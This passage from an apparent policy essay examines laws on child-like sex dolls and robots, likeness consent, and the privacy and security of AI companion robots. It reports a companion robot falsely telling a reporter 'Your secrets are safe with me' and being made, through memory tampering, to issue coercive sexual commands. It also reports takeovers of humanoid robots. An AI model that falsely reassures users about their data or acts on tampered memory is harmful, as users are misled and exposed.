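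France has acted against online marketplaces. On 3 November 2025 the retailer Shein stopped selling all sex dolls after a French agency threatened to bar it from the country and referred it to prosecutors, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Garrison Center's *Against Moral Panic*, an opinion column that opposes such bans. In December 2025 a Paris court refused the government's request to suspend Shein's French site for three months, finding this disproportionate because the company had withdrawn the products. The threat led one of the world's largest shops to remove child-like dolls within days, which no criminal statute could have done, but the shop also removed legal adult dolls.

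### How a court decides that a doll is child-like

Unlike a person in a photograph, who has an age even if nobody can prove it, a doll has no age, so a court can only consider what it represents.

In September 2019, Norway's Supreme Court decided whether a doll that a man had ordered from abroad depicted a child. Hendriks-Lundh (2023), in *Banning Childlike Sex Dolls/Sex Dolls that Appear as Children*, reports that he denied that it did and argued that section 311 was too unclear to convict him. The judges inspected the doll and relied on its appearance, giving less weight to the seller's description and treating no single measurement as decisive. Their overall impression was of a child far below 18, and they upheld the conviction.

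English prosecutors ask whether the doll's maker created it for sexual use, whether it has enough of a child's characteristics that it is plainly meant to be looked at and used because of them, and whether it is obscene. More adult characteristics do not exempt a doll that "unquestionably embodies childlike features". The jury decides whether the doll is childlike, as it decides the age of a child in an indecent image, and neither side may call an expert on the doll's apparent age. Other items the police found in the defendant's home are not relevant to whether the doll is obscene, but prosecutors can take them into account later, when they consider whether a trial is in the public interest.

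The main legal objection to this way of judging is that it is vague. People must be able to know in advance what they can be punished for, a principle protected by Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Grown women can be small or slight, and many dolls are smaller than life so that owners can lift them. Desbuleux and Fuss found that owners were unsure whether a small doll with an adult figure was illegal, and that the law also has trouble with the realistic baby dolls that collectors regard as art. Critics of the American bills argued that the bills' definition would cover adult dolls. Loibl and colleagues do not settle whether a ban should extend to unrealistic dolls and to those that mix childlike and adult features.

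The Norwegian judges replied that no legislature can list every future kind of depiction, and that the ordinary meaning of section 311 was clear enough. English prosecutors deal with the problem by bringing only obvious cases. A fixed measurement would give buyers more certainty, but manufacturers would design robots to just meet it, so an overall judgement is better.

A rule for manufacturers can fairly be much stricter than a criminal offence, because a maker who is refused approval loses only a sale and can change the design, while a convicted defendant may go to prison. An inspector can therefore keep doubtful products off the market by refusing approval unless a product unmistakably represents an adult, even though a court should convict only if a doll unmistakably represents a child.

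### The American constitutional problem

In 1996 Congress banned sexual images that appeared to show minors, even if no child had taken part in making them. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* in 2002. Twenty years earlier, the Court had let states ban child pornography because producing it abuses a child. Computer-generated images have no such victim, and the Court held that their link to later abuse was too indirect to justify a ban. The First Amendment still did not protect obscene material.

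The Supreme Court has never decided whether a doll counts as speech. If it does, a law against any doll with the features of a child would closely resemble the provision the Court struck down in 2002, and prosecutors would have to show that the doll was obscene. Even proof of obscenity would not support a ban on possession at home, because under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) a state may not punish someone merely for keeping obscene material there. The Court later made an exception for child pornography, but again because real children suffer in its production. If a doll is a device and not speech, the First Amendment does not apply, but federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether a state may ban the sale of sex devices.

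Bans on import and sale are therefore legally safer in the United States than bans on ownership, and the CREEPER Act restricted only trade. Its text also asserted that the dolls "not only lead to rape, but they make rape easier". The government had failed to prove that kind of causal link in *Ashcroft*. The bill's sponsors had no study showing one, and opponents criticized the bill for its lack of evidence and its vagueness.

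### Three grounds for a ban

Legislators have defended these laws as a way to protect children from abuse, keep abuse from seeming normal, and uphold public morals.

The argument from risk is the most common, and it depends entirely on evidence. In *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls* (2019), a review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, Brown and Shelling suggested that a doll might lead its user from viewing abuse images to committing abuse, or dull his sense of the harm because it gives no emotional response. They called these effects possible but unproven. Wineke Smid, a Dutch psychologist who specialises in assessing the risk of sex crimes, thought a doll was more likely to reduce the need for contact with real children, according to NL Times' *Banning child-like sex dolls will not reduce sexual abuse of children* (2022). She added that the state should ban things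 that are dangerous, not things that people find unpleasant.

Danish politicians came to support a ban on child-like dolls without new data. Parliament rejected a ban after a motion in 2017, when the national Council for Children warned that criminalising the dolls might lead to more assaults. By late 2021 the majority held that children should have the benefit of the doubt. Caution alone does not justify a ban, because a ban would itself endanger children if the dolls divert abuse rather than encourage it. A legislature that does not know which effect the dolls have needs some further reason to prefer a ban.

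Normalisation is one such reason. Hendriks-Lundh quotes the legal scholar Chatterjee, who argues that a legal trade could encourage people to see children as sexual objects. The effect is hard to measure, but the argument at least applies to trade, since advertisements and shop listings reach the public. It is a much weaker reason to punish a man whose doll nobody else knows about.

The remaining argument for a ban is that sexual use of a child-like doll is wrong in itself. The Dutch philosopher Litska Strikwerda reasons that such acts lack equality and reciprocity and so undermine respect for others. She would ban the dolls and robots unless evidence showed that they protect real children. She also acknowledges that, like computer-generated images, the dolls and robots have no direct victim and might give some people an alternative to abuse.

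Strikwerda's reason would also count against adult-like dolls, because sex with them is not reciprocal either. A better reason is what the doll represents. An adult-like doll can represent a woman who wants sex. A child can never validly consent to sex with an adult, so sexual use of a child-like doll always represents abuse. This also answers Desbuleux and Fuss, who ask why countries that fear doll use will carry over to behaviour towards people ban only child-like dolls, when far more men own adult-like ones. Banning only child-like dolls makes sense if the ban rests on what the act represents, but not if it rests on a prediction about behaviour.

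Many liberals will still object that criminal law should punish only harm to others. Erik van Beek, a Dutch sexologist, said a ban on the dolls would create a victimless crime. In December 2022, Norway's Criminal Law Council, which advises on reform, doubted whether moral condemnation alone could justify applying section 311 to dolls if they did not raise the risk of abuse and might lower it.

Danaher (2019), in *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, defends the contrary view, legal moralism, which holds that the immorality of an act gives the state a reason to restrict it, though not always a decisive one. He draws a comparison with the offence of desecrating a corpse, which exists because the act is disrespectful, not because it injures anyone. He is partly arguing against his own usual position, that societies should experiment with a new technology before they restrict it. In 2014 the roboticist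 Ronald Arkin had proposed that child-like robots might treat paedophilia as methadone treats heroin addiction. Danaher accepts that the case for a ban would weaken if researchers had a reasonable prospect of testing this. He concludes that they probably do not, because of what psychologists know about how desires work and the limits of what such studies could establish. He therefore recommends extreme caution.

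Desbuleux and Fuss are more hopeful. They would like therapists to try dolls under supervision, with a special licence to possess them, and note that the established German therapy programme also lacks convincing evidence. In a six-year follow-up they cite, 85.7% of participants reported new or further sexual offences after treatment, nearly all involving abuse images. This is a reason to look for a better treatment, but it isn't evidence that dolls would help. A licence for researchers would be compatible with a general ban on making and selling the dolls.

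### What studies of owners have found

Harper and Lievesley (2022), in *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls*, ran what they believe was the first empirical study of people who own such dolls. They advertised an anonymous survey on forums for doll owners and on two support forums for people attracted to children, then compared 85 men who owned a child-like doll with 120 men who were attracted to children but had no doll. The owners scored lower on a questionnaire about hypothetical child abuse, including on whether they would commit it.

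Fewer than half of the men answered that questionnaire, 38 owners and 41 others. By the formula used earlier for surveys of adult-doll owners, a study with groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Harper and Lievesley found a difference of 0.61. Estimates that only just reach significance in a small study tend to be too large, and nobody knows how the 47 owners who did not complete the questionnaire would have answered.

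The results are also mixed. After Harper and Lievesley adjusted for everything else they had measured, owners reported less arousal at the idea of abuse than the other men but expected to enjoy it more, and they admitted to more objectifying behaviour. These findings deserve little trust, because the model used 20 characteristics to distinguish between at most 79 men, and one odds ratio was above 7,000, which usually means that a model is fitting noise.

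The questions about past crimes are more direct. Of the owners who answered, 15 out of 74 (20%) said that as adults they had had sexual contact with someone under 16, compared with 16 out of 102 non-owners (16%). This difference could easily be due to chance. But with groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 16 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a rate among owners that was 50% higher than the rate among non-owners. The owners also did not say whether they offended before or after getting the doll, so the figures can't support either side.

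These findings rely on what the men chose to report while legislatures were debating whether to criminalise them. Harper and Lievesley acknowledge that nobody has linked scores on their questionnaire to actual offending. They did not define "child" or "doll" in the survey, and five of the owners said they were attracted only to adults. They questioned each man only once, so they cannot tell whether the dolls changed anyone.

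Desbuleux and Fuss describe surveys with the same limits. Users attracted to children reported less compulsive sexual behaviour after getting a doll, and a few reported less interest in real children. In a separate study, most participants were affected by the German ban, but only a few had given up their doll. A minority said the ban had raised their own risk of offending. This possibility deserves attention, but the people reporting it have an obvious interest in having the law repealed.

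These studies do not establish whether child-like dolls protect children or endanger them. The NSPCC, the British children's charity, supports the United Kingdom's bill while recognising this uncertainty. In the government's announcement, *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls* (2026), its acting head of policy, Abigail Gill, said there was no comprehensive evidence that the dolls prevent offences. She feared that using them could desensitise adults, as often happens with people who view indecent images. Her comparison is plausible but indirect, since it concerns pictures of real victims. The charity also considers anything that appears to normalise or mimic child abuse unacceptable, an objection that does not depend on the research.

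### Whether the laws reach a voice, a name or a persona

A silent doll can be child-like only in its body, but a robot can also have a child's voice, a stated age or a scripted character. The same software can run in a plainly adult body.

Most of the laws concern the object's physical form. Germany's offence covers a physical reproduction of a child or part of a child. The Texas and Massachusetts bills name robots as well as dolls, but both depend on whether the object has a child's features. English prosecutors must judge the doll "objectively and of itself". An adult-looking robot with the persona of a child would probably fall outside all of these. In research for the Dutch government, Loibl and colleagues used a wider definition that mentions a robot's ability to imitate behaviour through a computer program. The object must still represent a child or part of one, so a program alone would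 not meet the definition.

Older and broader laws may reach further. The Norwegian Supreme Court held that a "depiction" can be a text, a hologram or a performance, and a robot playing a child is giving something like a performance. Canada's child pornography law covers written material and audio recordings, though a court would have to decide whether speech that a language model generates on the spot counts as a recording. In England, the Obscene Publications Act can apply to a text sent to one person, even if the text is a fantasy, so a company whose server sent such text to a customer could be liable even if its robot had an adult body. No court appears to have tested this on a robot.

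The United Kingdom's new legislation seems to leave the gap open. SSS Learning's *Safeguarding* (2026) describes the dolls bill as a ban on dolls that replicate children's bodies. In *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls*, the campaign group CEASE welcomes the bill and asks for the same urgency over digital equivalents, which implies that the bill does not cover them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The offence targets realistic imagery, so it probably would not cover a spoken persona.

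A conduct rule can close the gap more easily than a criminal law, because the manufacturer controls the software. The rule has to cover characters the manufacturer did not write. RealDoll, for example, plans to let owners import a companion from another chatbot service, so checking the company's own personas would not be enough. The model has to refuse during the conversation, whatever character it is playing. The rule also has to apply to companion robots. A child-shaped one without sexual functions is a legitimate product, comparable to a toy, but its software must refuse all sexual talk.

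The rule could read as follows:

1. A doll or robot for sexual use goes on sale only if every member of an independent panel, judging the finished product as a whole, finds it clearly adult.
2. Nothing in its name, voice, stated age, persona, clothing, accessories or advertising presents it as under 18.
3. If a user asks it to present itself as a child, the robot declines and ends the session in the way already proposed for requests to act out rape.
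4. A robot with a child's appearance or persona has no sexual function and takes part in no sexual conversation.
5. No setting, payment, update or imported persona changes any of this.

### Robots that copy a real person

Portrait dolls copy a particular person, and so will UBTECH's customised U1 robots. Using a copy of someone's body without their consent wrongs that person. This objection, unlike the one behind the ban on child-like dolls, does not depend on showing that the copy makes its owner dangerous.

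American courts have already applied likeness law to robots, though not sexual ones. Samsung ran an advertisement in which a robot in a wig and gown stood beside a game-show board, and the presenter Vanna White sued. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, because its features were mechanical, but that it might still violate her broader right to control the commercial use of her identity. In 1997 the same court ruled that a jury should judge the resemblance between animatronic figures in airport bars and two actors from the television series *Cheers*. Courts would find it far easier to rule on a robot with a lifelike silicone copy of a real person's face than on either of these.

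This right of publicity varies among the many American states that recognize it, and it protects famous people best. California's statute sets minimum damages of $750, too little to deter a company that charges thousands for a custom doll. A woman whose former partner orders a copy of her may find that her likeness has no market value to prove, and she may never learn that the copy exists.

China's Civil Code forbids making or using someone's portrait without consent, subject to exceptions, and it counts a sculpture as a portrait if the person is recognisable. It protects the voice in a similar way. Copying a real person in a customised U1 would therefore require that person's consent. German law requires consent before anyone distributes or publicly displays a person's image, and for ten years after the person's death, that consent must come from relatives. Britain has no general right to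 one's image, so a celebrity who objects to a product usually has to show that buyers would wrongly think she had endorsed it.

Recent laws against sexual deepfakes cover only images, so they do not prohibit making a doll that looks like a real person. The American Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, makes it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person without consent. It would apply to photographs of such a doll only if they could pass for photographs of the real person.

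In practice the manufacturer's policy matters most, because its staff see the customer's photographs long before any court does. RealDoll has sold licensed dolls of porn performers, which shows that permission can be obtained and that people will pay for such dolls. The manufacturer has to get permission directly from the person depicted, because a policy of accepting the customer's word is worthless against a man who would lie to get a copy of his ex-partner.

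Consent to being copied must also cover the particular use. An actress who lets a company copy her face for a robot hotel receptionist has not agreed to a sex robot. UBTECH's plan raises this problem even though the company is not selling sex, because an owner can use a companion robot sexually whatever its maker intends. A parent who agrees to be copied for a child who lives far away should know that the face and voice may outlast that purpose and that the robot may get a new owner.

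The dead cannot be asked for permission to copy them, and their relatives may disagree. A widower might find comfort in a robot with his wife's voice, while her sister might find it unbearable. It is reasonable to let close relatives decide about a companion robot but not about a sexual copy, because nobody should be able to give sexual consent on another person's behalf, even after that person's death.

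People who let a company copy their face or voice can only partly withdraw their consent later. The company can delete the voice with a software update and stop making the face, but it can't take back the faces it has already sold. People should know this before they sign.

Copying a real child should be banned without exception. Chatterjee (2020), in *Child sex dolls and robots*, proposes new English offences for cases in which a real child is involved in a doll's creation, and thinks different considerations apply to fantasy creations. Copying an identifiable child wrongs that child whatever effect the doll or robot has on its user, so even people who are unconvinced by the harm arguments for wider bans can support this one. It would also be easier to defend in the United States, because the Supreme Court in *Ashcroft* did not rule on images altered to look like identifiable children and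 noted that such images harm real children.

Accidental resemblance is the hardest case for any likeness rule. A sculptor who invents a face will sooner or later produce one that looks like somebody, and that person should not have a veto over it. It is therefore better to test where the face came from than how similar it looks. The company would have to record the source of every face and voice, and an inspector could place an order with photographs of a person who has not agreed and see whether the company refuses it. Such a rule has these parts:

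1. A manufacturer does not use photographs, scans, recordings or the name of an identifiable person to make a doll or robot unless that person has agreed in writing, directly to the manufacturer, after an identity check.
2. The agreement states whether the product is for company or for sex, how many copies the manufacturer may make, and what happens to the voice and face data if the person withdraws.
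3. After a withdrawal the manufacturer makes no further copies and removes the voice and persona from those already sold at the next update.
4. Close relatives may agree to a companion robot that copies someone who has died. A sexual copy requires that person's own agreement, given while alive.
5. Nobody may agree to a sexual product that copies a person under 18, or that uses material from before the person turned 18.
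6. For every face and voice it sells, the manufacturer keeps a record of the source and shows it to an inspector on request.

These duties apply to companies, so they do not stop a skilled amateur from copying a real person. In 2016 Ricky Ma, a designer in Hong Kong, showed reporters a robot he had built at home for about $50,000, and viewers immediately recognised the face as Scarlett Johansson's. He was not selling it, so a rule for manufacturers would not have applied to him.

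## What the robots record and who can see it

A robot with a microphone and memory collects data about the people around it whenever it is on. Much of this is intimate data, meaning recordings, logs or inferences about a person's sex life, body, emotions or private conversation. Buyers presumably expect the robot to hear them, but may not know how many companies receive the data.

### One evening's data

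Suppose a man owns an AI doll with features that different companies already sell or plan to sell. It has an always-on microphone like the U1's, eye cameras and touch sensors like Model L's, a connection to ChatGPT like WMDoll's and a phone app like RealDoll's. One Friday he tells the doll about a quarrel with his brother. His sister calls, and he puts her on speaker. Later he has sex with the doll, and at midnight his subscription renews.

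| Record | What it reveals | Where processing happens | How long it can last | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Words, mood, breathing, who is at home | The robot, or a server that turns speech into text | Seconds, or years if a company keeps clips | Anyone within earshot, including the sister |
| Camera images | Faces, naked bodies, the bedroom | The robot, or the maker's cloud if the owner pays for video storage | As long as the storage plan runs | Anyone in view |
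| Touch and motor logs | When he had sex, for how long and in which positions | The robot, and the maker's server if the robot sends status reports | Until new logs overwrite old ones | Anyone else who uses the doll, though without a name |
| Transcript | The quarrel, his fantasies, his health | The language-model company's server | Whatever that company's rules allow | The brother, whom he talks about |
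| Stored memory | Conclusions about him, such as "lonely since the divorce" | The robot, the phone or the maker's server | Until someone deletes it | People he talks about often |
| App account | E-mail address, location, times of use | The maker's server | As long as the account exists | A partner who shares the phone |
| Payment record | Name, address, what he bought | The seller, the payment company and the bank | Several years, for tax purposes | Anyone who shares the bank account |

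The table gives possible lifespans because a buyer often can't find out the actual ones. Mozilla reviewed one internet-connected AI doll and could not find out what personal information it collected, since the maker had no privacy policy for the device.

A transcript costs almost nothing to store. Three hours of talk at 150 words a minute come to 27,000 words, or about 160 kilobytes, so one gigabyte would hold more than 6,000 such transcripts. A company therefore doesn't need to delete them to save on storage. Text is also much easier to search than sound.

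A sex robot's motor logs would be among its most explicit records, even though they look technical. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, found that the G1, a general-purpose humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, sends its maker a status report every 300 seconds. The report includes battery level, body tilt, and the position and temperature of the joints. If a sex robot sent the same report, a twenty-minute session would produce about four, and anyone who knew how the robot's joints were arranged could work out the sexual position from each.

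Even if a doll has no electronics, the seller's purchase records can expose its owner. In July 2025, someone stole customer data from Hello Cake, which makes sexual-health products, and it ended up on a public hacking forum. According to Have I Been Pwned's *Hello Cake Data Breach*, the file held 23,000 email addresses, along with names, home addresses, dates of birth and purchases.

### RealDoll's promise and the bare count

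Ennis, RealDoll's president, told Fullerton that the company does not read conversations and that "everything is stored on the user's local device," not in the cloud. The company would be able to read only how many times the owner physically interacted with the robot.

Her statement covers storage but not where the language model runs. A phone can hold the only saved copy of a conversation and still send each sentence to a server for the reply. RealDoll could avoid this by running a small open-source model on the phone or in the head. If the head, the app and the handheld toys share their memory over Bluetooth, it can stay in the house, but if they share it through an online account, a copy will pass through a server. The phone may also back up the app's files to Apple or Google overnight unless the developer excludes them.

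Although the count contains no words or pictures, it could show how often an identifiable person has had sex with a doll, because RealDoll could link it to a customer's account. Customers of its older system, RealDoll X, register with an e-mail address and a payment method. If the company reads the count daily, it can also work out dates: a rise from 41 on Friday to 42 on Saturday means the doll was used between those readings. A drop from three times a week to none could reflect an illness, a bereavement or a new partner. In a divorce, the other side's lawyer might ask a court for the figures.

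If the robot contacted the company's server every time the owner switched it on, the server's log would contain nearly the same information as the counter, so removing the counter would not be enough. The robot should check for updates at a fixed hour each day, whether or not anyone has used it.

RealDoll may want the count for warranty claims. In that case, the head could keep it and show it to the owner, who could read it out to a technician. To find out how many customers use the product at all, the company could use randomised response, a survey method designed for embarrassing questions. Once, each robot tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether it has been in use that month, and on tails it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. If *p* is the true share of robots in use, the share reporting "yes" is

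y = p/2 + 1/4, so p = 2y − 1/2

If 55% of robots report "yes", about 60% are in use. With 1,000 robots, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. A single "yes" is weak evidence that a particular robot is in use, because a quarter of unused robots also report "yes". Asking the same robot every month would gradually reveal whether it is in use, so the method suits occasional questions. It would not give a useful estimate for a group as small as RealDoll's twelve testers.

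### What an outside language model changes

When a doll uses another company's model, that company receives more than the owner's latest sentence. The model usually retains nothing between requests, so the doll's software resends the earlier conversation each time, along with the persona and the relevant memories. Even if the owner only says good night, the company may receive notes about his divorce.

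The provider also has its own rules for storage and review. Providers run automated checks for abuse, which are more likely to flag sexual conversations, and staff may read the flagged ones. Courts can override these rules. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in The New York Times's copyright suit against it. The order applied to new conversations until September. A doll maker that had promised to delete customers' conversations within 30 days could not have kept that promise for those the order covered.

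A doll maker can withhold a customer's name and account number from the company that supplies the doll's language model, but a customer who mentions his brother, his employer and his town has probably identified himself anyway. Sex-toy makers already use outside models. Lovense, which makes the AI-assisted doll Emily, added ChatGPT to its products in 2023.

### How intimate data has leaked

The best-known case concerns the We-Vibe, a vibrator that owners can control by phone. A 2014 update let its maker, Standard Innovation, record how often and how long customers used it and which settings they chose, according to the lawsuit described in Consumerist's *Company Behind “Smart” Vibrator To Pay $3.75M In Settlement* (2017). Two customers sued in September 2016, and the court let them proceed under their initials. Courthouse News reports that the company also collected e-mail addresses. It also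 reports that about 300,000 people had bought a We-Vibe and about 100,000 of them had used the app.

In March 2017 Standard Innovation agreed to pay $3.75 million and destroy the data. In a letter to its trade partners, published by Erotic Trade Only, it denied any wrongdoing and stressed that nobody had compromised the data. Fortune (2017) put the maximum payment for an app user at $10,000, while Courthouse News expected about $500. At $500 each, 7,500 claims would have used up the fund, so that estimate depended on fewer than one app user in thirteen making a claim. To claim, app users had to give their name and phone number and attest that they had used the app to control the vibrator, which many people would rather not do. The case resembles RealDoll's bare count, but We-Vibe's data was more detailed, and Ennis has disclosed the count in advance.

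On 26 March 2025 researchers told Lovense about two flaws in its account security. One revealed the e-mail address behind any username, and the other let an outsider take over an account without the password. Lovense has over 20 million users, according to Greenberg's *Lovense Sex Toy App Vulnerability Exposed User Email Addresses*. BeyondMachines' *Email disclosure and account takeover flaws* (2025) explains that the e-mail flaw matters so much because webcam performers publish their usernames for work and rely on a private address to avoid harassment.

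Lovense said it would need 14 months to fix the flaws, according to Paganini's *Lovense flaws expose emails and allow account takeover* (2025). One of the researchers, known as BobDaHacker, then made them public. By 30 July a fix was on its way to the app stores, and on 1 August the chief executive told Engadget (*A Lovense security flaw may be letting people take over accounts*, 2025) that both flaws were resolved and that there was no evidence of harm to user data. He also raised the possibility of legal action. By then, two Dutch retailers, Bol.com and EasyToys, had suspended sales. Publicity evidently led to a fix within days after four months of private reports had not, so a rule needs a deadline for repairs.

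Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* records that a breach in April 2026 exposed the data of more than 100,000 users of a sexual "AI girlfriend" service, including their prompts and links to the resulting images. 三伏 cites a 2024 review by Mozilla in which about 90% of 11 popular companion apps failed its minimum security standards.

The most serious known leak from a companion robot became public in October 2026 and involved Eiliko, a small talking robot from Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, in which the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations, about 190 per robot, and more than 31,000 children's profiles. The company's software had also drawn conclusions about users from their conversations. It described one 52-year-old woman as isolated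 and unable to trust her family, which is information a fraudster could use. Azdoufal searched the database for "suicide" and found users' questions about death.

The Verge then bought an Eiliko and had a reporter talk to it for ten minutes. When the reporter asked whether it shared what it heard, the robot answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." A language model produces such an answer because it fits the conversation, and has no access to the facts about the server. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He could also rewrite the robot's memory, and in one test he made it issue coercive sexual commands. The same access to a robot with motors could be physically dangerous.

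Outsiders can take over humanoid robots too. In September 2025 two researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1, that gave a nearby attacker full control. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes it as probably the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published a second way to take over the G1 from Bluetooth range that gave access to its cameras and speakers. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that a fixed version could not yet be confirmed. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree had already repaired part of the problem on its servers in July and released new robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack.

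The same article describes a new public database of robot flaws, in which only 127 of 255 robot-specific entries (50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. An owner who keeps a robot for ten years should expect some flaws to remain after the company stops supporting it.

Some accusations go further than the evidence. Mayoral-Vilches's summary claims that the G1 sends sound and images to servers in China, but the message printed in the report contains only status data. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a companion paper on the same robot, says that a limited inspection could not confirm that sound or video left the robot. The small amount of data sent is also evidence against the claim. In ten minutes the G1 sent about 215,000 bytes to two servers, while ten minutes of speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second would take 1.2 million. The G1 does have a proven fault,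 which is that it sends data about its own status without asking for consent, showing an indicator or offering a way to opt out.

### The law on intimate data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives data on a person's sex life the same special protection as data on health or religion. Article 9 forbids companies to process it unless an exception applies. An online shop may process a delivery address because it needs the address to fulfil the order, but Article 9 has no exception for fulfilling a contract, so in practice a robot maker needs the user's explicit consent even for data the robot needs to work.

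Explicit consent means a clear statement that covers a specific purpose, and the user must be able to withdraw it as easily as he gave it. A box marked "I accept the terms" is not enough. The man with the AI doll would have to agree separately to the company sending his words to a model provider and to anyone using his transcripts for training. If he refused the training, the doll should still work, because training is not necessary for the service he bought.

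A bare count almost certainly falls under Article 9, since it directly concerns a person's sex life. Article 9 also covers indirect evidence. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a partner's published name can be special-category data, because readers can infer sexual orientation from it. In 2021 Norway's regulator fined Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people, 65 million kroner for sharing data with advertisers without valid consent. The regulator reasoned that the fact that someone used the app was itself sensitive. By the same logic, a record of buying a sex robot would probably qualify.

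The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer goods to people in the EU, and its fines reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The most relevant enforcement case so far concerns Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. In February 2023 Italy's regulator ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for the processing, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective age check. These failures breached basic duties that apply to any company, so the regulator could punish Luka without deciding how Article 9 applies to a romantic chatbot. The fine came two years after the order, which shows how slow enforcement can be.

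The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of the product, including the maker's own cloud service. It entered into force in December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident, and to provide a fuller notification within 72 hours. The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then ship products without known exploitable flaws, encrypt data where appropriate, collect only the data that the product needs and let users permanently erase it. They must also repair flaws without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Meanwhile, the EU's radio equipment rules have imposed security requirements on internet-connected devices since August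 2025.

Lovense's 14-month timeline for a fix would be hard to reconcile with a duty to repair without delay. But the reporting duty already in force would not have applied to most of the cases above, because it covers flaws that attackers exploit, whereas good-faith researchers found these. The GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring a company to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

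The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly. In 2023 the home-camera company Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million after the FTC alleged that its staff could watch customers' private videos, and that one employee had viewed thousands from cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. In 2025 the agency took action against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, because its app let a Chinese company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. The FTC usually holds companies to their own statements and has more difficulty pursuing those that promise nothing, so Ennis's promise has some legal value to American customers.

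State laws add uneven protection. California treats information about people's sex lives as sensitive and lets consumers limit its use, but its law applies mainly to companies that have annual revenue above roughly $26 million or trade heavily in personal data. A startup selling a few hundred robots might not be covered.

### People who did not buy the robot

The man's sister never agreed to be recorded, and he cannot consent for her. The owner usually has no duties under the GDPR, because it exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption does not cover a company that receives the recording. If the sister mentions her cancer treatment on the speakerphone and the sound goes to a server, the company is processing her health data without her consent. The exemption also would not cover a car dealer with a U1 in its showroom.

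US federal law allows a conversation to be recorded if one participant consents, and the robot's owner could be that participant. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. If the owner leaves the room and the robot records his sister talking to a friend, no participant has consented. That recording could be unlawful under federal law too, though a court might have to decide whether anyone made it intentionally.

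Cases like this are common in ordinary homes. Among the Eiliko files that anyone could open was a recording with a baby crying in the background. Software can try to discard voices other than the owner's, but to recognise his voice it has to store a voiceprint, which is biometric data. It is simpler for the robot to stop saving anything once it detects a second speaker. This is less convenient for the owner, because the robot will not remember an evening when he had company.

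### Technical protections and what each costs

Local processing, in which the robot or the owner's phone does all the computing, keeps data from most of the recipients in the table. It also makes conversation weaker, because the strongest models do not fit on a chip like the U1's. Local processing uses power too, and 三伏 puts the U1's battery life at only two to four hours. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), a study of children using a robot at home, describes the same tradeoff between the better models of commercial services and the greater control that self-hosting gives families. The researchers also read each day's conversations at night to check that the children were safe. Nobody can do this for a robot that shares no data, so a suicidal owner would have to rely on whatever safeguards the local software contains.

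A physical sensor cut-off protects the owner even if the software is flawed. The families in that study received opaque tape to put over the robot's camera. A switch that cuts power to the cameras and microphones would protect them better, but a robot without a microphone cannot hear "stop". It would need a stop button within reach, or a separate chip that recognises only that word and has no storage or network connection. With its cameras off, the robot also could not tell which of two people present had said yes.

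Automatic blanking stops a robot from recording when a situation becomes private, and China's planned standard for humanoids would require something similar. But the robot has to observe people to recognise that they are undressing. If its software recognised 98% of private moments, it would still record six a year in a home with 300 of them. Fixed boundaries are more reliable. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers agreed with each family where the robot could go, limited the number of photographs, analysed images on the device and provided privacy switches. Some participants still found the robot intrusive. Nearly all use of a sex robot is private, so its recording should be off from the start.

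Short retention limits what any leak can expose. If Energize Lab had deleted transcripts after a day, Azdoufal would have found one day's conversations instead of 13 million. But companies advertise memory, and *Beyond Tasks* (2026), a proposal for animal-like home robots, notes that robots that adapt to people depend on experience accumulated over long periods. A compromise is to delete audio immediately and transcripts within a day, and to keep only a short list of memories that the owner can read and correct. *Designing Robots for Families* likewise suggests letting families inspect what the robot has captured. Anyone who later needs evidence, such as an owner whom the robot injured, would lose it under this compromise, so the robot should keep a separate local log of forces and emergency stops.

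Encryption protects data from outsiders on its way to a server, but some companies don't use it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) found that a robot lawnmower from Hookii sent its location unencrypted. Encryption does not protect the owner from the company if the company holds the key. With end-to-end encryption, only the owner's devices hold the key, but then an owner who loses their phone can lose the robot's memory, and the server cannot run a language model on text it cannot read. Encryption also makes it harder for owners to learn what their robot sends. Mayoral-Vilches could read the G1's reports only by capturing them on the robot before they were encrypted, so checking a company's claims by measuring network traffic is harder.

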